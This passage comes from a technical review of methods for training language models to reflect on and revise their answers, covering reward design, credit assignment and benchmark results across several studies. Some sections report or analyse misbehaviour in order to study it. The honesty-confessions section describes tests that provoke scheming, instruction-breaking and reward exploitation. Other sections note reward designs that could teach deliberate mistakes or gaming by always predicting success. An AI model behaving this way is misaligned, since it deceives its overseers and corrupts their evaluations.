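| Shared first program, then both turns | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

Sharing the first program clearly taught the model to revise more often, and the two-stage version produced the best final charts. But it scored only 0.5 points higher than a model that repeated more than half of its code, mostly because that model drew better charts the first time.

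The finished MM-ReCoder also learned from the judgement of a larger vision-language model, which can detect faults that the rules miss, such as overlapping text. It had a similarly small advantage, scoring 84.8 after two attempts, compared with 84.3 for a model that had the same preparation and then reinforcement learning on single answers. After four attempts it reached 86.5. Part of the gain came from repairing programs that had crashed. Among charts that rendered both times, the second attempt raised the average score by only 0.30 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.85 without this training.

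ThinkTwice also compares revisions of the same first answer. It samples eight answers to each maths problem and updates the model with ordinary GRPO. It then picks one of the eight at random, right or wrong, and has the updated model write eight revisions of it. A second GRPO update rewards correct revisions. The model receives an instruction to check its work but no hint about whether the answer is correct.

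Even without a progress bonus, this arrangement can teach the model when to change an answer. If the first answer is wrong, copying it fails, and a successful correction scores above the group's average. If the first answer is right, copying it succeeds, and a harmful change scores below average. The first answer gets no credit for a later correction, so training doesn't reward the model for making mistakes on purpose. Collapse is still possible in principle, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts copy a wrong answer.

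Jiao and colleagues found that, on the training problems, ThinkTwice corrected wrong answers at a rate that stayed above that of a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell almost to zero in the second half of training. They describe this as a shift from correcting errors to preserving right answers. The shift needs no schedule, because as the model improves, a smaller share of the answers available for revision is wrong.

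The main results are average pass@4 scores on five maths tests. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is right.

| Model and training | First answers | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 62.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, ThinkTwice | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| OLMo3-7B, untrained | 58.7% | 63.4% |
| OLMo3-7B, GRPO | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| OLMo3-7B, ThinkTwice | 64.2% | 69.4% |

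After revision, ThinkTwice scored 4.5 points higher than GRPO with Qwen, but its first answers were already 3.4 points ahead. With OLMo, its lead was 1.8 points on first answers and 3.3 after revision. Training on revisions thus seems to have improved the models' ability to solve problems at the first attempt at least as much as their ability to revise.

The untrained Qwen model gained more from revision than ThinkTwice did, 8.1 points compared with 6.3. But the untrained model had more wrong answers to fix, so its larger gain doesn't mean that training made ThinkTwice worse at revising. Jiao and colleagues also ran a better test, in which different models revised the same first answers. ThinkTwice produced the most accurate revisions whichever model had written the first answers.

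The gains a user sees might be smaller than the reported ones, for two reasons. Pass@4 counts a problem as solved if any of four answers is correct, so getting a single reliable answer would require a checker or some other selector. Jiao and colleagues also limited each answer to 3,000 tokens, and some of their examples show first answers that never reached a final result. In one geometry problem, the model chose a workable method but did not finish calculating the area until the revision. A longer limit on the first answer might have let it finish without a revision.

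### Credit for a late success

When a model makes several attempts, ordinary GRPO gives the whole run a single reward, so if the second attempt succeeds, training also makes the wrong first attempt more probable. Scoring each attempt separately avoids this, but Ildiz and colleagues show that training then no longer maximises the chance of eventually succeeding.

The two-attempt case shows why. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed. The chance of success by the second attempt is

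P = p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂.

A small increase in p₁ raises P by 1 − p₂ times that amount, because the second attempt would have solved some of the additional problems anyway. Likewise, a small increase in p₂ raises P by 1 − p₁ times that amount. Training already accounts for the factor 1 − p₁, since only runs with a failed first attempt contain a second one, but it does not account for 1 − p₂, so CAL-GRPO multiplies the first attempt's advantage by 1 − p₂. With more attempts, each attempt's weight is the estimated chance that all later attempts fail.

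Suppose the model attempts a problem in 20 runs, succeeding on the first attempt in 8 and on the second in 9 of the other 12. The estimate of p₂ is 9/12 = 0.75, so the first attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the second a weight of 1, before a final rescaling. Unlike an undiscounted progress bonus, this weighting never rewards a wrong first attempt more than a correct one. But as the model gets better at retrying, training puts less emphasis on being right the first time.

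Ildiz and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on MATH and on text mazes. CAL-GRPO had the highest success rate within two attempts, mainly because its second attempts were better. Scoring attempts separately, without the weights, produced better first attempts and needed fewer attempts on average. The unweighted method may therefore be better when retries need to be kept to a minimum. The results appear as training curves, and the MATH curves come from a single run. They averaged five runs for two of the maze sizes, but all methods ended up close to perfect on the smaller of the two.

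To prove that the weights give the correct gradient on average, Ildiz and colleagues assume that an attempt depends on the problem and the number of earlier attempts, but not on what those attempts contained. A model that uses its failed answer to find the mistake violates this assumption, although the weights may still be a good approximation. After a failure, the model is also told to review its attempts and then solve the problem again from scratch, so a success at the second attempt need not be a repair of the first.

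Progress-SQL instead uses corrections to teach a model to write better first queries, because the model gets up to four attempts at a query during training but only one when tested. After each failure in training, a program compares the query with the reference query and reports differences, such as a missing join between two tables. The reward for correctness is 2 at the first attempt and halves with each further attempt. A second reward equals the increase in similarity to the reference query from the first attempt to the last, with similarity measured from 0 to 1. If similarity does not increase, the model loses 0.25 instead.

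Zhang and colleagues found the halving essential. Without it, accuracy on BIRD, a test with large and realistic databases, fell from 64.3% to 47.5%, below the untrained model's 52.3%. On Spider, another database test, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 61.3%. They attribute the drops to the model relying on the feedback at the expense of getting the first query right.

The formulas suggest a more direct incentive. A query that runs and has the right format earns another 1 point in total. Taking the formulas as written, a correct first query then earns 1 + 2 − 0.25 = 2.75, with the 0.25 deducted because similarity did not increase. If the first query runs but is wrong, and the second is correct, the total is 2 + Δ, where Δ is the increase in similarity. This total is higher only if Δ is above 0.75, which requires a first query very unlike the reference. Without the halving, the total would be 3 +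 Δ, so any repaired mistake that increases similarity would earn more than a correct first query. An undiscounted progress bonus has the same flaw, which here would reward the behaviour that the single-attempt test penalises.

With the halving in place, training with several attempts improved first queries. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on single attempts reached 61.2% on BIRD, 3.1 points less than Progress-SQL. All of these Progress-SQL figures come from a vote over eight sampled queries. The single-attempt version also lacked the reward for similarity to the reference, so part of the 3.1 points may come from a more informative reward rather than from practice at correcting mistakes.

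## Should the reward go to the reflection or to the revised answer?

A checker can score a revised answer but not the reflection before it, so the reflection usually gets the same reward as the revision. But the two can differ in quality. A model may describe its mistake precisely and then make a different one in the revision. It may also identify the wrong step as the mistake and still reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh. Deciding which part of a text deserves the reward is called credit assignment.

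Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, measured how often reflections and results come apart in agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, an agent that had failed named the turn where it went wrong and restarted from there with its own advice in view. Shi and colleagues compared these diagnoses with labels from people and another language model. Early in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent came within one step of the labelled turn in 43% of cases. Its retry then succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 34% after a wrong diagnosis. For every 100 failures, that gives roughly:

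| Diagnosis | Retry succeeds | Retry fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 31 | 12 |
| Wrong | 19 | 38 |

A reward for every reflection that precedes a success would go to 50 reflections, 19 of them wrong, and would miss 12 correct ones. Later in training, the agent located 63% of its errors, but about one in five successes still followed a wrong diagnosis.

The reward from a single retry is noisy, but better reflections earn more on average. If q is the chance that a retry succeeds after a given reflection, the reward is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is q. Averaging over m retries would divide the variance, q(1 − q), by m, but would take m times as much compute. Comparing several reflections on the same failure also cancels out the chance that a retry would have succeeded regardless of the reflection. The gap between 71% and 34% may overstate the value of a good diagnosis,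 though, since errors that are easy to locate may also be easy to fix.

### A separate model for reflections

One way to give reflections their own reward is to have a separate model write them. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, used GPT-3 or GPT-4 as the agent and left it unchanged. They trained only a 7-billion-parameter model, LongChat, which reads a failed attempt and writes a likely cause and a new plan. The agent then retries with this text in its prompt. If the first attempt scored G₁ and the retry scores G₂, the reflection earns

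G₂ − G₁.

This is a progress bonus with none of the side effects described in the previous section. The agent isn't being trained, so it can't learn to fail on purpose. As with SCoRe's bonus, subtracting the first score doesn't change which text is best for a given failure.

Yao and colleagues trained a reward model on these ratings, then trained the reflection model against it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a KL penalty. At test time, the reflection model writes several reflections and the reward model picks one (best-of-N).

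One argument is that the change in score from the first attempt to the retry mostly reflects the quality of the reflection, because the agent always chooses its most probable next token. This removes the randomness of sampling, but any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one, can change what the agent does. A useless reflection can therefore get credit for a lucky retry.

The table shows success rates with GPT-3 as the agent. The baseline is Reflexion, the prompted method described earlier, with GPT-3 also writing the reflections. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description.

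| Test | No retry | Reflexion, 1 retry | Retroformer, 1 retry | Reflexion, 4 retries | Retroformer, 4 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34% | 42% | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | 62.7% | 76.9% | 97.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| WebShop | 33% | 35% | 34% | 35% | 36% |

On ALFWorld, Retroformer had solved 28 more of the 134 tasks than Reflexion after one retry, even though a much smaller model wrote its reflections. On the other two tests, which have 100 tasks each, the methods differed by only four questions and one purchase after four retries. The table also doesn't separate the effect of training the reflection model from the effect of choosing among its candidate reflections.

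A published example shows that a reflection can be useful without being accurate. The agent had to name the *Teen Titans* spin-off in which a certain actress had a role, and it answered with both the original series and the spin-off. The untrained model's reflection repeated the failed plan. The trained model's reflection correctly pointed the agent back to the word "spinoff", but it also included the false claim that the agent had failed to find the series. The agent had found it but had also named the original series.

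### Rewarding only the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write both the answers and the reflections, and controls which of its tokens the reward affects. The model attempts a task, and a checker marks the attempt. The process ends there if the attempt is correct. Otherwise, the model receives a message that it failed, with a request for a short explanation that will help it do better. It writes this reflection, then tries again with the failed attempt and the reflection in its context. The checker marks the second attempt, and a correct one earns a reward.

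Bensal and colleagues use GRPO to compare several reflections on the same failed attempt, and they set the advantage of every token outside the reflection to zero. A correct second answer earns the reward, but training doesn't directly make that answer more probable. They write that nothing happens when the second attempt fails. Under the GRPO formula, however, a reflection followed by a failed attempt scores below its group's average whenever another reflection in the group is followed by a successful one, so training makes the first reflection less probable.

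To save computation, they collected failures in advance by sampling up to 64 answers to each question and keeping questions the model failed. Training was sometimes short. Llama 3.1 8B needed only 100 steps and fewer than 2,000 different questions for one of the two tasks.

That task was function calling, with data from the APIGen dataset. The model reads a request and a list of software tools, and must produce a call with the right tool and exactly the right parameters. The table gives accuracy on 12,000 test questions. "Second try" counts questions solved on either attempt.

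| Model, function calling | First try, untrained | Second try, untrained | First try, trained | Second try, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 47.5% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 73.7% | 76.6% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8% | 76.9% | – | – |
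| Palmyra X4 (73B) | 79.9% | 83.5% | – | – |

The second task, Countdown, is to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that equals a target, using each number once. It has 15,000 test problems.

| Model, Countdown | First try, untrained | Second try, untrained | First try, trained | Second try, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18.8% | 29.0% | 33.9% | 47.3% |
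| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38.6% | 45.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.2% | 49.9% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 25.5% | – | – |
| Palmyra X4 (73B) | 46.8% | 51.6% | – | – |

With two tries, the trained Qwen2 7B slightly outperformed the untrained 72B model on function calling, and the trained Qwen2.5 7B did the same on Countdown.

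Training mostly improved the first try. On function calling, it raised the four small models' first-try accuracy by an average of 7.8 points. The gain from a second try grew from 3.5 points to 4.7, which accounts for 1.2 points of the 9.0-point improvement in two-try accuracy. (Bensal and colleagues give the second-try gain before training as 4.5 points, which appears to include the three large models.) On Countdown, first-try accuracy rose by 12.3 points, and the gain from a second try grew from 4.8 points to 8.6.

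The gain in points understates how much the retries improved, because the trained models had fewer failures left to fix. The average share of failures fixed on retry rose from about 9% to 13% on function calling and from 6% to 12% on Countdown. But even after training, a typical model failed again on almost nine out of ten of the problems it retried.

The models' first answers improved even though training never rewarded them. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect may have improved the models' reasoning in general, but their other measurements point to a narrower effect. After training, the models did no better on general tests of knowledge and maths, and Qwen2.5 7B lost about 2 points on both GSM8K and MATH. Reflections on a failed task often restate its rules, and the same weights produce both reflections and answers. A model could therefore learn the rules of Countdown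 through its reflections and then follow them in its first answers.

The error counts fit this explanation. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B used numbers it had not been given in 73.7% of its first answers before training and in 34.3% after, while the share of equations that missed the target rose from 14.4% to 30.2%. Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, almost stopped missing the target but used numbers it had not been given more often than before. Restricting the reward to reflection tokens evidently didn't prevent the models from specialising in the task.

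The checker decides when the model retries, at test time as well as in training, so this is not intrinsic self-correction, and the model never revises a right answer. This setup is realistic for Countdown, since anyone can evaluate an equation, but the function-calling checker compares the call with a reference answer, which a user wouldn't have. The tables also don't include a second try without a reflection, so some of the fixes may be due to resampling alone.

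### Training on the steps after the mistake

Shi and colleagues' method, R3L, trains the reflections and the corrected actions in different ways. For each task, the agent makes four ordinary attempts. It reflects on each one, classifying the outcome, explaining the cause, suggesting an improvement and naming the turn where things went wrong. Unless it judges the attempt fully successful, it returns to that turn and continues from there with the reflection in its prompt.

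Shi and colleagues remove the reflection from the corrected attempt before training on it. The agent learns to take the better actions without the reflection, so it doesn't need to reflect at test time.

The original and corrected attempts are identical up to the turn identified in the reflection. In ordinary GRPO, an agent that takes nine good steps and fails on the tenth becomes less likely to take any of the ten. R3L gives the shared steps no weight, so it trains the agent only on the steps from that turn onwards. It also multiplies positive advantages by 3 so that many failures don't outweigh a few successes.

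The agent learns to write reflections by imitation. If a retry scores higher than the original attempt, the agent trains on the reflection that came before the retry. This filter has the credit problem described at the start of this section, because it accepts the 19 lucky reflections along with the 31 good ones.

The table shows how often a retry scored higher than the original attempt, averaged over training. ScienceWorld is a simulation of school science experiments.

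| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.7% | 23.7% | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.8% | 31.6% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.9% | 36.5% | 19.6% | 27.1% |

Retries worked best in ALFWorld, where Shi and colleagues say failures tend to be single wrong actions that are easy to identify. In one example, the agent spent 25 steps circling the same furniture in search of a keychain and never looked at the second armchair. In its reflection, it recommended searching systematically from the beginning, and the retry took eight steps. For maths, the agent's guidance came from comparing its attempt with the correct answer and included the type of error, so those retries had oracle feedback.

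Shi and colleagues removed parts of the method and retrained the 1.5B model. The scores are average rewards, which for ALFWorld and GSM8K are the share of tasks solved.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| All steps get credit | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| No extra weight for successes | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.685 |
| No reflection or retry | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.562 |
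| Ordinary GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.474 |

Leaving out the shared opening helped slightly in all three columns. On ALFWorld the gain was 0.014, or two of the 140 test tasks. That could easily be chance, since ordinary GRPO scored 0.720 here and 0.780 in another of the paper's comparisons with the same model and number of samples. Reflection made a larger difference, especially on GSM8K, but some of that difference came from preventing a loss in performance during training. The original model scored 0.665 on GSM8K before this training, which used a different set of maths problems for all of these models.

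They also tested a baseline based on *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, which scored 0.878 on ALFWorld. This baseline trains on the corrected attempts as well as the reflections, so it doesn't show what happens when only reflections earn the reward. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* itself did not train a model on the revised answers, so we can't tell from either study whether it is better to reward the reflection or the revised answer.

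### Scoring the reflection itself

A developer can judge the reflection directly instead of relying on the retry. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, did this by giving each training example a reference reflection to compare against. They damaged correct sequences of tool calls by putting a call in the wrong order, repeating one, leaving one out or corrupting a call's arguments. A language model then compared the damaged call with the original and drafted an explanation of the error. Two annotators spent 18 days editing about 5,000 of these explanations.

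In training, the model sees the failed call and its error message, and writes a reflection followed by a new call. Leaving out an optional closing message, the main part of the reward is

(w_r · s_ref + w_c · s_call) / (w_r + w_c).

Here s_ref measures how similar in meaning the reflection is to the edited one, from 0 to 1, and s_call is 1 only if the new call matches the original exactly. The weights for these two scores are w_r and w_c. Another factor lowers the reward for missing or extra parts, and if the result is close to zero, the model gets a small reward for overall similarity instead.

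A good reflection thus earns some reward even when the call after it is wrong. But the method computes one advantage for the whole output, so a poor reflection still benefits from a correct call. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of a diagnosis, since a reflection can be right in a way the annotators didn't anticipate.

On about 1,000 held-out failures, Su and colleagues compared different ways of getting Llama 3.1 8B to repair a call:

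| Method | Repaired in one try | Repaired within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Prompt asking for a reflection | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| Imitation of the edited examples | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 26.4% |

Reinforcement learning did best, but in a single try it still repaired fewer than one call in twenty. Qwen3 4B improved from 9.6% to 14.9%. The test failures came from the same four kinds of damage as the training failures, which probably makes them easier than other kinds of mistakes. On BFCL v3, a separate test of long conversations with tools, the three trained models gained 2.0 to 4.5 points. Su and colleagues did not train a model with w_r set to zero, which would have shown whether rewarding the reflection mattered.

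Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, instead reward a reflection for judging the attempt correctly. After each attempt, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson for later tasks. The reflection's reward is

task reward × 1 if the prediction is right, or × 0 if it is wrong.

No retry is needed, so a lucky second attempt can't add noise. But multiplying by the task reward means that if a failed attempt earns zero, the agent gets nothing for recognising the failure. It could then maximise this reward by always predicting success. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained agent's predictions eventually became more accurate, while an untrained reflector's became less accurate. But the agent was also succeeding more often, so always predicting success would have become more accurate too. Separate accuracy figures for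 successful and failed attempts would show whether the agent had learned to recognise its failures.

The lesson is part of the same reflection, so its tokens also earn the reward for a correct prediction, whether or not the lesson is any good. RetroAgent judges the lessons in another way. It stores them and gives each a usefulness score u, which starts at 0.5. When the agent uses a lesson in a later task, the score moves towards that task's result:

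new u = (1 − β)u + β × result.

The agent then chooses high-scoring lessons from similar tasks, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A lesson can therefore get credit from several tasks instead of one retry, but this credit affects only which lessons the agent reads, not how it writes them.

The table compares the trained reflector with a version that only prompts the agent to reflect. The prompted version also receives the true outcome and a contrasting attempt. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

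| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary GRPO | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted reflection | 91.7% | 78.9% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained reflection | 95.6% | 82.3% | 38.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary GRPO | 72.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted reflection | 93.1% | 71.9% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
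| Llama 3.1 8B, trained reflection | 91.4% | 80.5% | 24.5% | 59.9% |

Both versions clearly outperformed GRPO, but not all of the improvement came from reflection. On WebShop, just changing how GRPO discounts rewards over time raised Qwen's success rate from 66.9% to 74.7%, about half of the full system's gain. Training the reflections helped in six of the eight cases but lowered Llama's score on Sokoban by almost 15 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act.

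A cleaner test varied only the weight of the reflection reward. With Qwen on WebShop, success rose from 75.8% at zero weight to 82.3% at full weight. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that rewarding reflections helps beyond rewarding results alone. The benefit also seems to depend on the stored lessons. When the agent couldn't read them at test time, the trained and prompted versions scored almost the same, 77.1% and 76.8%. More accurate predictions did not guarantee better results. Letting the trained reflector compare two attempts gave the most accurate predictions but only 77.1% success.

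The advantage also shrank when the agent could try again. Within three attempts, the trained version solved 99.0% of WebShop tasks and ordinary GRPO solved 97.1%.

### Honest reports without a revision

A reflection rewarded for accuracy doesn't have to lead to a revision. In December 2025, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answers, the researchers ask it for a confession, a report on whether the answer complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions and where it fell short. Another model judges the confession only on its honesty.

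The confession's reward has no effect on the answer's reward. If admitting a shortcut lowered the answer's score, training would encourage the model to hide it. Because the rewards are separate, an honest report of a bad answer can earn the full confession reward. In RetroAgent, by contrast, the reward for recognising a failure shrinks with the task reward. Conversely, if the confession's reward also counted towards the answer, the model might learn to commit faults that are easy to confess, much as a shared progress bonus can encourage mistakes that are easy to fix.

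The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge. The assumption is most plausible for blatant violations, where inventing a cover story is harder than admitting the violation. It is less plausible for errors the model doesn't know it has made, since even an honest model can't report those.

Joglekar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking and tested it in situations designed to make it invent facts, break instructions, scheme and exploit flawed rewards. The model often admitted what it had done, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Averaged across the tests, the chance that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses, so it isn't the share of violations that went unreported.

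A confession doesn't correct the faulty answer. A developer could use the confession to reject the answer, warn the user or trigger a revision, but the honesty reward doesn't train the model to write a better answer.

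## How are revisions rewarded when there is no answer key?

No answer key can show whether advice is helpful or a short story is good. For such tasks, the reward has to come from a learned reward model or from a language model prompted to act as a judge. Fix and break rates don't apply, because no checker has marked the first answers right or wrong. Researchers instead report how often a judge prefers the revision to the original (the win rate) and how often it prefers the original (the loss rate). The win rate minus the loss rate replaces the net change in accuracy, but its reliability depends on the judge's.

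### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used revision to make a model less harmful without human labels of harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then prompted the model to say what was harmful about its reply (the critique) and to rewrite it. In the revision, the model called getting into the neighbour's wifi an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model went through four rounds of critique and revision for each of about 183,000 prompts, and each round used one of 16 written principles, picked at random.

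Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model to give the revised replies directly, along with ordinary helpful replies. They did not filter the revisions by reward. A later reinforcement learning stage used rewards from a preference model, which had learned about harm from a language model's comparisons. Those rewards were for single answers, so the finished assistant answers once without revising.

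Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with 52-billion-parameter preference models trained on human comparisons. The harmlessness score and the score from a model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness rose with every revision, but the score for helpfulness alone fell. Some of that fall is intended, since refusing to help someone break into a network is less helpful to that person. When they read samples, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later improvements were harder to see.

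They also warn that preference-model scores become less well calibrated at high values. A higher score for the fourth revision than for the third is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the fourth.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking some models to revise directly. Critiquing first made small models' revisions less harmful, but the difference was barely noticeable for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For a large model, the instruction to remove harmful content evidently accounted for most of the improvement. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

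### Smaller models and legal principles

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested one round of critique and revision on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse by deleting one direction from the internal activations, so that any improvement would come from the revision. They gave each model 90 harmful requests.

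The two models based on Llama became much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved little, usually because they didn't notice the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to make a harmful reply better. Llama 3.1 failed differently, often identifying the problem but then adding a warning and leaving the harmful content in place.

Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that the differences depend on model architecture and reasoning ability. But deleting the refusal direction also damaged some models more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen's score fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, while Llama 3.1's fell by less than a point. Qwen's poor critiques may therefore be a side effect of the deletion.

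Training on unfiltered revisions can introduce new faults, as a replication of the training procedure on Llama 3 8B shows. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, fine-tuned the model on its own revised replies and then applied DPO to comparisons made by GPT-4o. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's score on a benchmark of ordinary conversation also fell by 9.8%, mostly because of worse replies in the second turn. Some replies also ended in endless polite farewells. Zhang traced the farewells to repeated emojis in many of the revisions used for training. Zhang suggests that a larger model might have been less affected, but didn't test one.

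More specific principles may produce better revisions. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the general principles with articles of the French penal code. A classifier assigns each request to one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. The model then critiques its reply against the relevant articles and revises it once. The paper compares this method with four rounds of critique and revision in the style of Constitutional AI. Neither method involves training.

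The table gives the share of harmful replies to 1,000 adversarial prompts, first as judged by GPT-5 and then as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Original reply | General principles, four rounds | Legal articles, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% / 66.3% | 14.5% / 19.2% | 3.6% / 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% / 94.1% | 29.5% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 30.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% / 66.0% | 14.9% / 19.2% | 5.0% / 6.8% |

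The judges disagreed by up to 13.5 points about how many replies were harmful, but both ranked the legal method first for every model. The legal method also took less than half the time.

However, the advantage may not come from the law. The legal method's revision prompt also forbids anything that could encourage harm, even in fiction, and calls for an empathetic tone. Delage and colleagues didn't test that prompt without the articles. They also left out requests that fit none of the five themes, for which the method has no articles.

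We can learn little about helpfulness from their results. The judges also gave each revision a score of 0 or 1 that was supposed to take helpfulness into account. In every case, the share of revisions that scored 1 and the share judged harmful add up to exactly 100%, so helpfulness made no difference to the totals.

### PIT: rewarding the gap between two answers

Principles are harder to write for a goal such as helpfulness. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that a model asked to make an answer more helpful tends to add detail, which can take the answer off topic. The paper's method, PIT (ImPlicit Self-ImprovemenT), learns from human preferences what counts as an improvement.

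The data consist of prompts, each with a better answer w and a worse answer l. Wang and colleagues divide them into three equal parts. They use the first to train PIT by imitation to write w when given the prompt and l, the second to train a reward model, and the third to supply prompts for reinforcement learning. An ordinary policy, trained separately on the same kind of data, writes the first answers. PIT, which is the same size, only revises them and does not write a reflection.

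PIT's reward model reads the prompt and two answers, and outputs one number, g(new, reference), for how much better the new answer is than the reference. The scores should come out in this order:

g(w, l) ≥ g(w, w) ≈ g(l, l) ≥ g(l, w).

Replacing a bad answer with a good one should score highest, and replacing a good one with a bad one should score lowest. Repeating an answer should fall in between, whatever its quality. For each pair of scores in this order except the two in the middle, the loss includes a term

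−log σ(higher score − lower score),

which makes five terms in total.

The identical pairs (w, w) and (l, l) may look pointless, but the method doesn't work properly without them. Wang and colleagues first trained the reward model only to score (w, l) above (l, w), and it learned to ignore the reference. The formulas show why this was possible. If g(new, reference) is simply an ordinary score r(new), then

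g(w, l) − g(l, w) = r_w − r_l,

which is the usual preference loss. The model can minimise it without ever comparing the two answers. With identical pairs, the loss also depends on

g(w, l) − g(w, w) and g(l, l) − g(l, w).

In each of these differences, the new answer stays the same and only the reference changes. A reward model that ignores the reference gets a difference of zero, so its loss on each term stays at 0.69. To lower the loss, it must take the reference into account.

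Wang and colleagues also tried giving the reward model fixed targets of 1 for an improvement, 0.5 for a repetition and 0 for a deterioration. Its accuracy on 500 held-out examples was about 5% lower.

In one dataset, the trained reward model gave negative scores to pairs of identical answers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for repetition, but the loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Copying the first answer is unattractive mainly because a real improvement scores higher, but copying is still safer than making the answer worse.

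As with SCoRe's progress bonus, subtracting the first answer's score doesn't necessarily change the training. *PEGRL* (2026), which trains models to edit machine translations, proves that under GRPO, rewarding the improvement is equivalent to rewarding the revision's own score. To discourage copying, *PEGRL* gives zero reward to an unchanged translation if its estimated quality is below a threshold.

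A gap reward model therefore needs to judge pairs more accurately than an ordinary one to be worth the trouble. On 128 held-out comparisons from each dataset, PIT's gap reward model agreed with the labels 72.7% of the time for summaries, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. For synthetic instructions with several requirements, the figures were 96.1% and 87.5%. For conversations with an assistant, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used for most of their other experiments, both models scored 65.6%.

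### Why PIT needs two stages

PIT has to improve the policy's answers, which are already much better than those in the training data. On the conversation data, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the human-preferred ones 71.9% of the time, and preferred the latter 17.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with answers that are easier to improve. In the first stage, PIT revises answers from the dataset, both the better and the worse ones. In the second, it revises new answers from the policy. Both stages use a KL penalty.

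Wang and colleagues also trained a version with each stage alone. An independent reward model compared each version's revisions with the original answers in 1,000 conversations:

| Training | Revision better | Original better | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.5% | 36.1% | +4.4 |
| Second stage only | 28.9% | 28.7% | +0.2 |
| Both stages | 46.3% | 32.3% | +14.0 |

PIT trained with only the first stage was never trained on the policy's answers, so it faced the same distribution shift that harms models fine-tuned on stored revisions. With only the second stage, it seldom produced an improvement to learn from. Its reward stayed around the level for answers no better than the original, and 42% of its revisions tied with the originals, compared with 21% for the full method.

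### Which judge is right?

The table shows win rate minus loss rate, in percentage points. The judge is a small reward model from Open Assistant, an open-source project, and was not used to train PIT. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used Self-Refine, which prompts the policy to revise its own answers.

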